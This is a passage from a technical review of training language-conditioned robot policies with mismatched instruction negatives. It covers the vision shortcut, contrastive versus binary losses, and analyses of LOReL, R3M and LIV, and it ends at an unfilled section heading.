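# Training robot policies with wrong instructions: mismatched negatives and contrastive losses

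## Why robots are trained on wrong instructions

Language-conditioned imitation learning teaches a robot to carry out written or spoken commands. A person steers the robot through a task, usually many times, while cameras and motor logs record each attempt. Someone then labels each recording with an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer". A neural network called the policy learns to output the recorded action from the camera image and the instruction. Most recent policies start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and are called vision-language-action (VLA) models.

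Training raises the probability that the policy π assigns to each recorded action a, given the view v and the instruction l, by minimising the average of −log π(a | v, l). It pairs each recording only with its correct instruction and never shows the policy the same view with a wrong one. A policy that ignores the instruction may therefore do no worse in training than one that uses it.

Since 2021 researchers have tried to close this gap by pairing recorded behaviour with instructions it does not fulfil, and training a representation, a reward model or the policy itself to tell these bad matches from good ones. How much the robot learns depends on which wrong instructions it sees. It can reject "close the microwave" for a recording of two toy blocks just by knowing the names of objects, but telling "red block on blue block" from "blue block on red block" requires *binding*, which means attaching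 each attribute and relation to the right object.

### The vision shortcut

Operators collecting robot data typically repeat one task in one fixed scene, according to *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Images with a cabinet then almost always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", so a policy can predict the action from the scene alone. Relying on the scene in this way is called the *vision shortcut*.

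Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration of T frames supplies T images and T actions but only one instruction. This imbalance is harmful only because, as they point out, frames from recordings with different instructions rarely look alike, so nearly every frame goes with just one instruction.

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the words can contribute. Write H(l | v) for the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the view is known. It is zero if the scene settles the task, and log 10 = 2.30 if ten instructions are equally likely (logarithms here are natural unless a unit says otherwise). Write I(a; l | v) for the information that action and instruction carry about each other beyond what the view already supplies. Then

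I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v).

The inequality holds because uncertainty about a sentence cannot be negative. The action therefore cannot provide more information about the instruction than the image leaves uncertain. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same limit applies to what the instruction can add about the action. If the scene already determines the task, the instruction adds no information about the action.

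Xu and colleagues apply the ceiling to training loss. The same quantity also equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, l), the gap between the best loss a policy can achieve without language and with it. If H(l | v) is at most a small ε, ignoring language raises the best achievable loss by at most ε. They conclude that training ends up at the vision-only policy because it is simpler. This does not follow from the inequality, which only limits how much using language can lower the loss. Whether a particular network learns to use language for a small reduction in loss depends on its pretraining and optimiser, and has to be tested experimentally.

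The bound is also an average over frames, which can mislead. Suppose ten tasks share one kitchen, and only the first tenth of each recording is ambiguous, because after that the arm is visibly heading for the stove or the drawer. The average uncertainty is then 0.23, a small term in the loss, even though the robot chooses its task in those early frames.

### Training a policy without any words

Lian and colleagues measured how much worse a policy performs if it never sees an instruction. They compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model joined to a network that generates actions, one with its instructions and one with the language masked throughout. They trained one pair of policies on tabletop tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and tested them on 24 tasks with 50 trials each. They trained another pair on all four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tested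 them with 500 trials per suite.

| Success rate in the pilot runs of Lian and colleagues | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene is paired with one task. In LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share the same bowls, stove and drawer, and the success rate of the policy that receives no instructions falls to 9.8%. A robot would score about the same if it always carried out the same one of the suite's ten tasks, whatever the request.

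The 97.4% beside it is as important, because ordinary imitation, with no wrong instructions, learned to use the words once the data made it impossible to succeed without them. (Telling ten familiar sentences apart is a modest use of language, and keywords may be enough for it.) Lian and colleagues therefore regard ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution. They defend their own method, which adds a term to the policy's loss, as a way to get more out of data that would be expensive to collect again.

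Average success on RoboCasa differed by three points with and without language, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 26% without language to 60% with it for moving an object from a plate to a bowl, but fell from 70% to 46% for putting a bottle in a cabinet. With fifty trials per task, these figures are noisy, but the plate-to-bowl gap is too wide to be noise, so language did help on some tasks.

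A third pair of runs used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real-robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but a difference of about 60% seems too large for that description. On SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the policy trained without language almost never succeeded, while the ordinary version of the architecture had a success rate of 55.2%. The shortcut was available in this data too, but it was a much worse substitute for reading the instruction than in RoboCasa.

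Their attempt to measure H(l | v) directly is less convincing. They used trained models to predict the instruction of a LIBERO-Goal recording from its images, and found a loss of 8.51 nats per token for the ordinary policy and 9.47 for LangForce. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) They interpret the ordinary policy's lower loss as overconfidence. But if LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions are equally likely, there are only 2.30 nats of uncertainty for the *whole sentence*, so neither figure can be close to the entropy of the data. Both probably mainly reflect how badly the models predict text after action training.

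### Policies that did learn with words

A policy trained without language shows that the words were unnecessary, but not that a policy trained with them ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports tests of that second possibility, in which official LIBERO models were run with the instruction removed. OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA model, still succeeded in 69.1% of trials on average, and π0.5, another widely tested model, in 51.7%.

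Dependence on the scene is a matter of degree. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that an empty prompt cut π0.5's success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, with 500 trials per figure. So π0.5 relied on its prompt even on LIBERO-Object, where the architecture that Lian and colleagues trained without words reached 99.6%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the policy had not seen an empty prompt in training.

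A policy can react to an instruction without understanding it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two failures that appear when the request changes but the scene does not. OpenVLA-OFT sends the arm to the same location as before, which is the vision shortcut. π0.5 and its predecessor π0 respond to the new request, but send the arm to where the requested object was during training, even if the object is now somewhere else. The paper calls this an *instruction shortcut*. It limits what one can expect from training on wrong instructions, because if every recording has the cup on the left, a model can reject all the wrong instructions by learning that "cup" means "left".

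A policy with either habit would do badly on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO that swaps the positions of objects or asks for a different object in the same scene. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0% success rate for both OpenVLA and π0 in every LIBERO-PRO suite.

### Kinds of wrong instruction

Making a wrong example is cheap: take a recording, detach its sentence and attach another. Suppose the recording has a robot placing a red block on a blue one. Paired with any sentence that this behaviour does not fulfil, it is a *mismatched negative*, an example of a bad match for use in training. (One can equally keep the sentence and replace the recording.)

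A *random negative* replaces the correct instruction with one from anywhere in the dataset, usually from another scene, such as "close the microwave". A *hard negative* uses an instruction similar to the correct one. It may come from another recording at the same table, such as "put the green block on the blue block", or it may swap two words in the correct instruction, as in "put the blue block on the red block".

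Some pairs are mislabelled. "Stack the two blocks" may be treated as a mismatch because it came from a different recording, even though the robot did stack the two blocks. Such a *false negative* teaches the model to reject a correct description. The risk tends to grow as negatives get harder, because sentences from the same scene are more likely to match the behaviour by accident. For example, a robot that puts a bowl in a closed drawer has to open the drawer first, so it also fulfils "open the drawer".

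### Two losses and the score they aim at

Let x stand for the recorded behaviour, views and actions together, and let s(x, l) be a number that a network assigns to the fit between x and the sentence l. Binary cross-entropy treats each pair as a yes-or-no question. For a correct sentence l and a wrong one l′ the loss is

−log σ(s(x, l)) − log(1 − σ(s(x, l′))), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The function σ turns the score into a probability that the pair is genuine. If half the pairs are genuine and half come from shuffling sentences and recordings independently, the true probability is p(x, l) / (p(x, l) + p(x) p(l)). The average loss is smallest when σ(s) equals this, which happens at

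s*(x, l) = log [ p(x, l) / (p(x) p(l)) ].

An ideal model scores a pair by comparing how often its two parts occur together with how often they would by chance. A pair that occurs 50 times as often as chance would predict scores log 50, or about 3.9. An unrelated pair scores zero, and a pair that occurs less often than chance would predict gets a negative score.

InfoNCE replaces the yes-or-no question with multiple choice. The loss comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it to predict coming stretches of speech, images and text. For one recording and K candidate sentences, of which l₁ is correct, it is

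−log [ exp s(x, l₁) / Σⱼ exp s(x, lⱼ) ].

A uniform guess gives a loss of log K. The ideal score is again the log ratio, but InfoNCE recovers the ratio only up to an arbitrary factor that depends on the item held fixed, whereas the binary loss recovers it exactly (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025, *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*). With the recording x fixed, adding any amount c(x) to the scores of all its sentences leaves the fraction unchanged.

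Such a score can rank sentences for a given recording, but it is not guaranteed to rank recordings correctly for a given sentence, which is what a robot's reward model must do. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar problem in control, where the action with the highest score need not be the one most likely to reach the goal. Its method adds a penalty to limit the arbitrary term. Another solution is to train in both directions, choosing among sentences for each recording and among recordings for each sentence. At a joint optimum, the arbitrary term can depend on neither the recording nor the sentence, so it must be a constant.

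Ryu and colleagues advise against treating a low InfoNCE loss as a measurement of how much information recordings and sentences share. With K candidates, log K minus the loss is a lower bound on that amount. If the true value is 2 bits and K is 64, the bound cannot exceed about 1.93 bits. In their experiments, a corrected estimator did not produce more useful representations. The information quantities are better used as a guide to what a loss rewards.

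### What random negatives reward

The chain rule of information splits what a whole recording reveals about its instruction into two amounts:

I(l; v, a) = I(l; v) + I(l; a | v).

I(l; v) is the information the scene gives about the instruction, and I(l; a | v) is what the action adds. The ideal score for random negatives splits the same way, into log [p(l | v) / p(l)], which does not depend on the action, and log [p(l | v, a) / p(l | v)], which relates the instruction to what the arm does in that scene. Random negatives therefore reward recognising the scene as well as understanding the action. In a dataset where the scene determines the task, the action term is close to zero, and the contrastive loss brings back the shortcut it was meant to remove.

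In a hypothetical dataset of 100 scenes, each scene has four tasks, each task has its own sentence, and all 400 tasks are equally common. Identifying the sentence takes log 400 = 5.99 nats of information, of which the scene supplies log 100 = 4.61 and the action log 4 = 1.39. With InfoNCE training on 64 candidate sentences, the correct one and 63 drawn at random, a model that recognises the scene but cannot tell its four tasks apart has an average loss of about 0.39, compared with 4.16 for guessing. An ideal model still has a loss of about 0.11, because the random draws sometimes include the correct sentence. Learning to distinguish the tasks by the robot's actions can therefore lower the loss by only about 0.28.

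If the negatives are drawn from the same scene, recognizing the scene no longer lowers the loss. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove the general result for images and dialogue. They show that if the negatives come from a distribution that already takes part of the input into account, InfoNCE bounds only the information that this part does not explain. If that part is the view v, the wrong instructions l come from p(l | v), so they describe other tasks in the same scene. All the candidates then suit the scene equally well, and only the link between action and instruction can lower the loss.

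A small speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues fits this argument. They trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording from several candidates, then tested how well its features identified phones, the basic sounds of speech. When the negatives came only from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, the model could reject many of them by voice, and accuracy was 57.3%. With other recordings by the same speaker, it was 64.6%. Mixed speakers also gave 64.6% when the negatives included pieces of the current recording, so adding some hard negatives to the easy ones was enough to match the same-speaker result.

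Same-scene sentences exist only where people recorded several tasks in one scene, which they mostly did not do in datasets with a strong vision shortcut. If p(l | v) contains a single sentence, there is no wrong one to draw, so somebody has to record more tasks per scene or write new sentences. A same-scene negative may still be easy to tell apart from the correct instruction. For example, "put the bowl on the stove" and "open the drawer" contain different nouns, so keyword matching, which ignores word order and grammatical role, can separate them.

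### A swapped sentence and its price

A model that ignores word order gives "red block on blue block" and "blue block on red block" the same score for any recording, because they contain the same words. If both are among the candidates in InfoNCE, the correct one can receive at most half the probability, so the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693. With binary cross-entropy, the best single score for both sentences is s = 0, which gives a loss of log 2 on the correct pair and log 2 on the swapped one.

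That is a large penalty when it applies. But if each batch is one set of candidates and only one batch in 100 contains such a swap, ignoring word order adds only about 0.007 to the average loss, compared with a loss of 4.16 for guessing among 64 candidates. In practice the increase is usually even smaller. A batch of 64 recordings shares its 64 sentences, and a swapped pair affects only two of the recordings, so the average increase is roughly 0.0002. Correcting other errors reduces the loss far more, and such a small difference is easily lost in the variation between batches.

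Image-text models show the effect. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) scrambled the words of the captions in two standard collections and had four models match captions to images. Most of the models lost little accuracy. The researchers infer that a model can reach a low contrastive loss without using word order, because these collections seldom contain captions that differ only in word order.

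The loss still has the right target. Its ideal score, the log ratio, differs between a sentence and its swap as long as the two go with different behaviour. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn the distinction, since 0.007 is still more than zero. But this is guaranteed only for sentences that occur among the candidates. If nobody ever wrote "blue block on red block", more data of the same kind would not determine its score.

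Adding a sentence with swapped words to every candidate set also raises the loss for a model that ignores word order, to the full 0.693 each time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adding a caption with swapped words for each image and including similar images in the batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on a test that asks which of two objects stands in a given relation to the other, where guessing gives 50%.

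## LOReL, a reward classifier trained on wrong instructions

Early work used bad matches to train reward models, which are networks that judge whether behaviour fulfils an instruction. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018) trained one in a grid world of coloured blocks, using commands in a formal language with meanings such as "put a red circle above a blue square". Its negatives paired each command with states that the policy had reached while trying to follow it. As the policy improves, more of these states fulfil the command, which makes them false negatives. The researchers therefore discarded the 75% that the reward model scored highest, and the policy reached a success rate of 99.5%. It did as well on commands held out of training. This is evidence of binding, although the network received the grammatical structure of each command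 instead of having to learn it.

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) trained a reward model for the video game Montezuma's Revenge that compared a description with the share of time the player spent on each action. Some negatives used a wrong description drawn at random, and others paired the right description with random action shares. The extra reward raised the number of completed episodes by 60%, but the model received neither the screen nor the order of the actions, so it could not connect "ladder" with anything in the picture. *ELLA* (2021) reports that its reimplementation did not repeat the strong performance in changing environments, where single actions reveal less about the task.

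In *PixL2R* (2020), the same three researchers, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, moved to camera images of a simulated robot arm. They point out that a network trained with random wrong descriptions may learn only whether the named object is present, not whether the arm is using it. They therefore took each wrong description from another object in the same scene, if there was one. Even so, the model did not need grammar. When they averaged the word vectors, which discards word order, the robot completed 138 episodes on average, compared with 127 for the original model and 79 without any language reward. They explain this by saying that the words present are often enough to identify the task in this domain.

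### How LOReL learns a reward

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a physical robot, using a method called LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning). The recordings include random arm movements and half-finished attempts, which a robot should not imitate, but a person can still describe what changed between the first image and the last. LOReL uses these descriptions to learn what counts as success, and a separate planner chooses the robot's movements.

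The reward is a classifier R(s₀, s, l). It takes the first image s₀, a later image s and an instruction l, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether the change from s₀ to s fulfils l. (The letter s stands for an image here, not for a score.) Training uses binary cross-entropy. For an episode that ends in image s_T, and a bad match with images s₀′ and s_T′, the loss is

−log R(s₀, s_T, l) − log(1 − R(s₀′, s_T′, l)).

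Since the classifier sees two images and nothing in between, it cannot learn instructions such as "close the drawer slowly".

In simulation, Nair and colleagues used only the first and last image of each episode as a positive example. They had far less data from the real robot, so there they accepted any pair with one image from the first quarter of the episode and one from the last quarter. A 50-step episode then yields roughly 150 positives, some of them wrong because the robot had already started the task in the first image or had not yet finished it in the second.

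There are two kinds of negatives. The first pairs an instruction with both images from an episode that has a different instruction. The second keeps the correct images but reverses their order, so that "open the drawer" goes with a drawer that starts open and ends closed. A reversed pair contains the same objects as the correct one, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by recognising objects. Each training batch contains equal shares of positives and negatives of both kinds.

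DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed during training, turns the instruction into a vector of 768 numbers. A convolutional network encodes the two images, and a few more layers combine the results. To limit overfitting, the researchers shift and recolour the images and add random noise to the sentence vector. The noise pushes the classifier to treat sentences with similar vectors alike. That should help with synonyms, but it could also make it harder to tell apart two sentences that differ only in word order.

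To choose actions, LOReL needs a second network that predicts future images from the current image and a series of actions. This network trains on all recordings and uses no language. In simulation, the planner samples 200 sequences of 20 actions, predicts the final image for each, and scores those images with R. It then samples new sequences resembling the best 10%, and after three rounds the robot carries out the best sequence. On the real robot, it plans five steps at a time, then plans again from a new image. The planner always ranks different futures for the same instruction, which the binary loss supports but InfoNCE over sentences alone does not guarantee.

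### Which negatives mattered

The simulated scene contains a drawer, a faucet, a black mug and a white mug. Nair and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of random movement. A program described each episode using the true positions of the objects, producing 2,311 distinct instructions. They tested six instructions: open the drawer, close the drawer, turn the faucet left, turn the faucet right, move the black mug right and move the white mug down. Over three training runs, with 100 trials per task in each, LOReL succeeded in 56% of trials, much more often than a policy that imitated the same recordings.

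In simulation, success fell from 56% to 27% without the wrong-instruction negatives, but only to 55% without the reversed ones, according to the paper's supplement. Nearly all the benefit of the negatives therefore came from the wrong instructions. Removing them also made the training data much easier to fit, so classification accuracy is a poor way to compare rewards trained with different negatives.

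This simulation suits random negatives unusually well. Every episode has the same four objects, so a negative from any other episode is a same-scene negative, and the classifier has to look at what changed. Random movement also produces opposite outcomes. A reversed drawer opening looks like a drawer closing, but the dataset already has real closings to use as negatives for "open the drawer", so the reversed pairs add little.

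The real robot was a Franka arm at a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and loose objects. The 3,000 episodes came from another project, where the robot had been learning by trial and error. Crowd workers wrote two descriptions of each episode, and 1,699 of the descriptions were distinct. Nair and colleagues kept 1,600 episodes after dropping those where the workers said the robot did nothing or its behaviour was unclear. They then retrained the classifier several times, leaving out one part of the method each time.

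| Success in 10 trials per task | LOReL | No reversed negatives | Only first and last images as positives | No episodes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 32% | 26% |

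Without reversed negatives, successes on the drawer and stapler tasks fell from 18 in 30 trials to 3, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Success on the reaching tasks did not change, probably because the last image alone shows whether the gripper is next to the marker, whereas judging "open" requires comparing two images.

None of these runs removed the wrong-instruction negatives, so only the simulation experiment measures what those contribute. The drop from 66% to 36% is evidence that the time-reversed negatives help. The other two columns show that the reversed negatives were not uniquely important, since with only 1,600 episodes the average fell by at least 30 points whichever part was missing.

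Nair and colleagues attribute the contrast with simulation to the smaller dataset and more varied scenes, which make it easier to overfit to objects. Another possible reason is that reversing drawer openings supplied closings to serve as negatives, and the real data probably contained few of those. Workers wrote "open the left drawer" or "open left drawer" 241 times, but no plain command to close a drawer is among the 25 most frequent descriptions.

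That explanation does not account for the stapler task. A stapler that moves from one spot to another also moves when the images are reversed, so the reversed pair is a false negative for "move the stapler". Yet removing such pairs reduced successes on the task from five to none. The pairs may have helped by teaching the classifier that a visible stapler is not enough for a reward, but ten trials are too few to tell.

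Nair and other researchers later adapted LOReL's loss for R3M, a visual representation for robots, and some later reward models, like LOReL, train on reversed video. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) reports retraining five earlier reward models for comparison, and LOReL was one of the two strongest.

### Synonyms and contrasts

Nair and colleagues also reworded the six simulated commands using words the classifier had never seen in training. Success was 56% on the original commands, 51% with a new verb ("rotate faucet left"), 51% with a new noun ("turn tap left"), 47% with both changed, and 46% on phrasings by nine volunteers, such as "Spin nozzle left". When they trained the text encoder from scratch instead of using pretrained DistilBERT, success was 40% on the original commands, 17% with a new verb and noun, and 21% on the volunteers' phrasings. They trained both versions with the same kinds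 of negatives, so the tolerance for synonyms comes mainly from DistilBERT's pretraining.

Rewording an instruction does not change the task, so a robot that ignored its instructions entirely would score just as well with the reworded ones. Testing whether instructions affect what the robot does requires keeping the scene fixed and changing the task by altering as few words as possible.

Some of the six commands come close to this, since they ask for opposite movements of the same drawer or faucet. But a trial counted as a success if the object moved far enough in the right direction at any point (2 cm for the drawer), so an arm that pushed the drawer back and forth could pass both drawer tests. The mugs are weaker evidence about colour, because the black mug always had to go right and the white mug always down, so colour and direction never varied independently. No two commands used the same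 words in a different order, and keyword matching would have been enough for all six.

The training data did contain sentences that require binding. When several objects moved, the program joined the phrases with "and", so one episode might be labeled "turn the faucet left and move the black mug right" and another "turn the faucet right and move the black mug left". A classifier that ignores word order cannot tell these two labels apart. But with more than 2,000 distinct labels, a random negative is seldom the swapped version of the correct sentence. The six test commands were also all single phrases.

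The real robot could have passed both the left-drawer and right-drawer tests by pulling the nearest open drawer, without using the words "left" and "right". Each trial began with the arm near the target drawer, which was already slightly open, and pulling it out one more inch counted as success. Opening the left drawer, reaching the marker and reaching the cabinet make a better comparison, because the arm started all three tasks from the same place, give or take 5 cm. The robot succeeded in 90%, 70% and 80% of trials, respectively. The instruction must have influenced its behaviour here, although the nouns alone would have been enough to tell the tasks apart.

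Later researchers adopted the simulated tasks and their rewordings as a benchmark for imitation learning. *LISA* (2022), which splits instructions into short skills, reports results for each task. Its policy closed the drawer in 100% of trials but opened it in only 20%, while the simpler policy it was compared with closed it in 10% and opened it in 60%. A policy that usually pushed the drawer shut, whatever the request, would produce a pattern like LISA's. The averages over all six tasks, 40% for LISA and 15% for the simpler policy, don't show this pattern.

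The benchmark remains difficult. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares six imitation methods on it. The best of those that work from images is the paper's own, which averages 50.1% across the original commands and the four kinds of rewording. LOReL's five figures from 2021 also average about 50%, though the test conditions may differ.

### When different wording means the same task

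LOReL treats any two instructions that differ in wording as different tasks. In the real-robot data, workers described episodes as "open the left drawer" 140 times and as "open left drawer" 101 times. An episode with the second description can therefore become a false negative for the first.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how much the mislabelled negatives lower the classifier's output. If all 1,600 episodes kept both of their descriptions, about 3% of the negatives for "open the left drawer" would be episodes labelled "open left drawer". With equal numbers of positives and wrong-instruction negatives, and ignoring the reversed negatives, the ideal output for a correct match would be 1 / (1 + 0.03), or 0.97 instead of 1. If "open the drawer" and "open drawer" also always meant the left one, the share would rise to 6% and the ideal output would fall to 0.94. Unrelated behaviour still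 scores close to zero, so correct matches still rank above it. This is consistent with what Nair and colleagues report, that they could learn an effective reward despite the mislabelled pairs.

The simulated labels cause a different problem because the program listed every change in an episode. An episode gets the label "open the drawer" on its own only if nothing else moved. If the arm also nudged a mug, the episode gets a longer label and can appear with "open the drawer" only as a negative. An ideal classifier would therefore learn that "open the drawer" means opening the drawer and disturbing nothing else. The trained network probably learns something between this and the ordinary meaning, because it is also trained on the phrase inside longer correct labels. The program also listed the changes in random order, so an episode in which four objects moved could get any of 24 equally correct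 sentences, but this does little harm.

False negatives matter more when the negatives are hard. To teach LOReL left from right, one could draw the negatives for "open the left drawer" only from the other common descriptions of opening a drawer. These occur 282 times among the 25 most frequent descriptions, and 101 of those occurrences are "open left drawer". At least 36% of the negatives would be false, and the ideal output for a correct match would drop to 0.74 or less.

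## R3M, LIV and DecisionNCE, aligning video with language

LOReL learned its reward from recordings of the scene where the robot would later work. Such recordings are slow to collect, but large collections of videos of people cooking and tidying already exist, with a short caption for each clip. These videos contain no robot actions to imitate, but they can train an image encoder, a network that turns a camera image into a vector of features. Researchers then freeze the encoder and train a small policy on its features, using a modest number of robot demonstrations.

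Captions help select which visual features a network learns. To determine whether "putting the apple on the plate" fits a clip, the network needs to represent where the apple and the plate are, but not what the wallpaper looks like. The wrong examples are clips paired with a caption from a different clip. They shape the features that the policy receives, but the policy trains only on correct demonstrations.

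### R3M's two losses

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trains an encoder on Ego4D, a dataset of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video. It combines two contrastive losses with a small penalty that keeps the features sparse.

The time-contrastive loss uses no captions. Take three frames oᵢ, oⱼ and oₖ from one clip, in that order, and a frame o′ from another clip. If d is the distance between the features of two frames, the loss is

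−log [ exp(−d(oᵢ, oⱼ)) / ( exp(−d(oᵢ, oⱼ)) + exp(−d(oᵢ, oₖ)) + exp(−d(oᵢ, o′)) ) ].

R3M's time-contrastive loss is low when frames close in time have similar features, and frames from later in the clip or from another clip have different ones.

The language loss adapts LOReL's classifier, with a network G that scores the first frame o₀ and a later frame against the caption l. If o₀′ and oⱼ′ come from another clip, the loss is

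−log [ exp G(o₀, oⱼ, l) / ( exp G(o₀, oⱼ, l) + exp G(o₀, oᵢ, l) + exp G(o₀′, oⱼ′, l) ) ].

The first term in the denominator is the correct match. The second has the same clip and caption but stops at the earlier frame oᵢ, so the score has to rise as the task progresses. The third keeps the caption but takes both frames from another clip, which makes it a mismatched negative. In practice R3M uses three other clips from a batch of 16 as random negatives. Ego4D's clips come from recordings several hours long, so two of them may show the same room, but the sampling does not favour such pairs.

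A network can make this loss small without binding. With one correct pair, one earlier frame and three other clips, guessing gives a loss of log 5 = 1.61. Matching the caption's nouns to the clip usually rules out the other three clips, which lowers the loss to log 2 = 0.69. If the network also measures how much the image has changed since the first frame, it can rule out the earlier frame too, and the loss approaches zero. LOReL's reversed negatives were stricter in this respect, because a reversed pair contains exactly as much change as the original and differs only in direction.

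### What the captions add to R3M

Nair and colleagues tested the frozen features on 12 simulated tasks, training a separate policy for each. They also trained an encoder without the language loss.

| Success rate with frozen features | R3M | Without the language loss |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Kitchen, 5 tasks | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| MetaWorld, 5 tasks | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Adroit, 2 tasks | 65.0% | 45.6% |
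| Average of the three simulators | 62.4% | 53.2% |

None of these policies receives an instruction. Language makes the largest difference on Adroit, where a robot hand turns a pen or carries a ball to a goal visible in the image. The captions must therefore have improved the features in some general way, perhaps by making objects easier to pick out, as Nair and colleagues suggest. But removing the language loss also removes its comparison of earlier and later frames, which doesn't depend on words. Training with captions shuffled among the clips would have shown how much of the nine-point difference depends on the captions' meaning.

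On a real arm in a student apartment, with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks, policies using R3M's image features succeeded in 56% of trials. Policies using the image features of CLIP, the image-text model from the first section, succeeded in 24%. Here too, each policy learned only one task, so these results are evidence of better vision but not of better instruction following.

### LIV, a value function joined to CLIP's loss

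A policy that takes instructions also needs features for sentences. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that the similarity between an image and a sentence could also serve as a reward. Training started from CLIP and continued on EPIC-KITCHENS, a dataset of about 90,000 captioned first-person clips of people working in kitchens.

One part of the loss comes from reinforcement learning and, like R3M's time-contrastive loss, uses no captions. Let g be the last frame of a clip, which serves as the goal, and let V(o; g) be the scaled similarity between the features of frame o and those of g. LIV treats V as a value function in which every step before the goal costs 1. For a frame o and its successor o⁺, the value should therefore satisfy V(o; g) = −1 + γV(o⁺; g), where the discount γ is slightly below 1. With o₁ as the starting frame,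 the loss is

−(1 − γ) V(o₁; g) + log E exp[ V(o; g) + 1 − γV(o⁺; g) ],

where E is an average over pairs of successive frames. The first term raises the value of the starting frame. The second penalises frames whose value is higher than the next frame justifies. Together they make the similarity to the goal climb steadily over the clip.

The other part is InfoNCE between last frames and captions. If c(g, l) is the cosine similarity of their features, the loss is

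−log [ exp c(g, l) / E exp c(g′, l) ],

where E averages over the last frames g′ in the batch. Ma and colleagues derive this from the value loss. They replace the goal image with the caption and consider a video that consists of its last frame repeated. Then o and o⁺ are the same frame, and the value loss reduces to InfoNCE plus 1. The proof lets the frames in the second term range over the whole dataset, not just the clips with caption l, and this is where the mismatched negatives enter.

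The negatives are the last frames of other clips in a batch of 512, with no preference for clips from the same kitchen. Because the caption is compared with a single image, a frame can match "open the fridge" largely because a fridge is in view. A still frame also cannot show which way an object moved. During pretraining, Ma and colleagues add a version of the value loss that uses earlier frames and takes the caption as the goal. They leave it out when they fine-tune on robot data.

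### Policies that take instructions

Ma and colleagues trained one policy per environment, with the instruction as an input. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with five tasks, the policy succeeded in 29.3% of trials with LIV's features, 22.0% with CLIP's, and 18.7% with R3M's plus sentence vectors from DistilBERT. On the six commands from LOReL's simulation, the success rates were 30.6%, 19.4% and 12.7%, in the same order.

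Ma and colleagues remark that telling these simulated tasks apart does not rely heavily on language. To test whether language still helped, they replaced each sentence with an arbitrary task number. LIV's success rate fell to 17.6% in the kitchen and 26.1% on LOReL's tasks. But on LOReL's tasks, the CLIP and R3M policies did better with the number than with the sentence, at 28.6% and 18.1% respectively. They suspect that LOReL's long labels, which string several commands together, have vectors too similar to separate. A task number still identifies the task, so the experiment measures whether a sentence is more useful than an arbitrary label, not how well the policy would do without any instruction.

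Ma and colleagues came closest to removing language when they fine-tuned pretrained LIV's encoders on each environment with both losses, the value loss only, or InfoNCE only. The success rates were 32.3%, 17.3% and 15.1% respectively in the kitchen, and 35.8%, 20.3% and 21.4% on LOReL's tasks. Fine-tuning with either loss alone was worse than no fine-tuning. The kitchen has only 250 demonstrations, and Ma and colleagues blame overfitting there, so part of the drop without InfoNCE may reflect damaged visual features and not a loss of language. The effect also depends on the initial weights. When these were random, the value loss alone did slightly better on LOReL's tasks than both losses together (30.6% against 27.8%).

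Ma and colleagues' real-robot experiment is a better test of language. An arm had to put an apple, a pear or a pineapple into a tray, a black pot or a green pot, with 100 demonstrations for each of the nine combinations. They note that the policy cannot infer the right action from the image alone. The policy using LIV reached a much lower training loss than the others, which they take to mean that the others failed to connect the instruction with the action. They then gave the robot three commands in a row, which left fruit in places it had never occupied in training. The robot carried out at least two of the three commands in 13 of 30 sequences with LIV and in 2 of 30 with R3M.

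This is good evidence that LIV's features make instructions easier to use, although the robot demonstrations also helped because they paired the same table with nine different commands. It is weaker evidence of binding. The robot always moves a fruit into a container, so "apple", "black" and "pot" identify the task in any order.

### Rewards under a random instruction

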